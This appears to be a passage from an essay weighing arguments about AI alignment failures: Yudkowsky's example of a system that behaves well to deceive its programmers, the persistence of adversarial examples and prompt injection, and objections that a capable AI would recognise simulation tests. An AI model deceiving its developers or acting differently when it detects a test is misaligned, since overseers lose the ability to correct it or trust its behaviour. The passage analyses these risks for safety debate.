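Yudkowsky's example of a failure that appears late is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. Only a fairly capable system could do this. If, for lack of better information, one guesses that this problem appears about midway through the sequence of alignment problems, then about half of the problems will appear later still. The persistent classes do not support this guess. Researchers found adversarial examples in small, harmless networks, and prompt injection in a translation task, years before agents could spend money. But these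 cases cannot refute the guess either, because a list of known failures omits any that have not yet appeared. OpenAI's long-running model is weak evidence that new abilities bring new failures, though OpenAI noticed those in time to respond.

Whether any AI failure will be irreversible depends on what future systems can do and what people allow them to control. Recorded incidents so far are a poor guide to both, and the persistence of known failures does not show that any failure will be irreversible.

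Persistence matters more to whether developers can solve a problem in advance. Belrose and Pope's proposal to test AI in simulations would help them do so. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that a sufficiently capable AI would recognise a simulation, and that success in controlling systems below human ability is little evidence about systems above it. Byrnes adds that repeatable tests assume a model that stays the same, whereas an AI that keeps learning, as people do, would be different after reading the morning news. Belrose replied that their argument does not require future AI to resemble language models, as long as developers can directly adjust its internal workings.

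Yudkowsky agrees that producing failures early would help if developers predict the right ones, manage to produce them and find solutions that carry over to stronger systems. The history of persistent failures gives reason to doubt that solutions will carry over, because many defences stopped the attacks they were built against but failed against new ones. It does not show whether developers can predict future failures or produce them safely.

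Even a good solution helps only if people use it. Byrnes would remain pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because some people would build dangerous systems without it. Websites widely adopted parameterised queries only after years of breaches. If the first breach were irreversible, developers would have to adopt the solution before seeing the harm.
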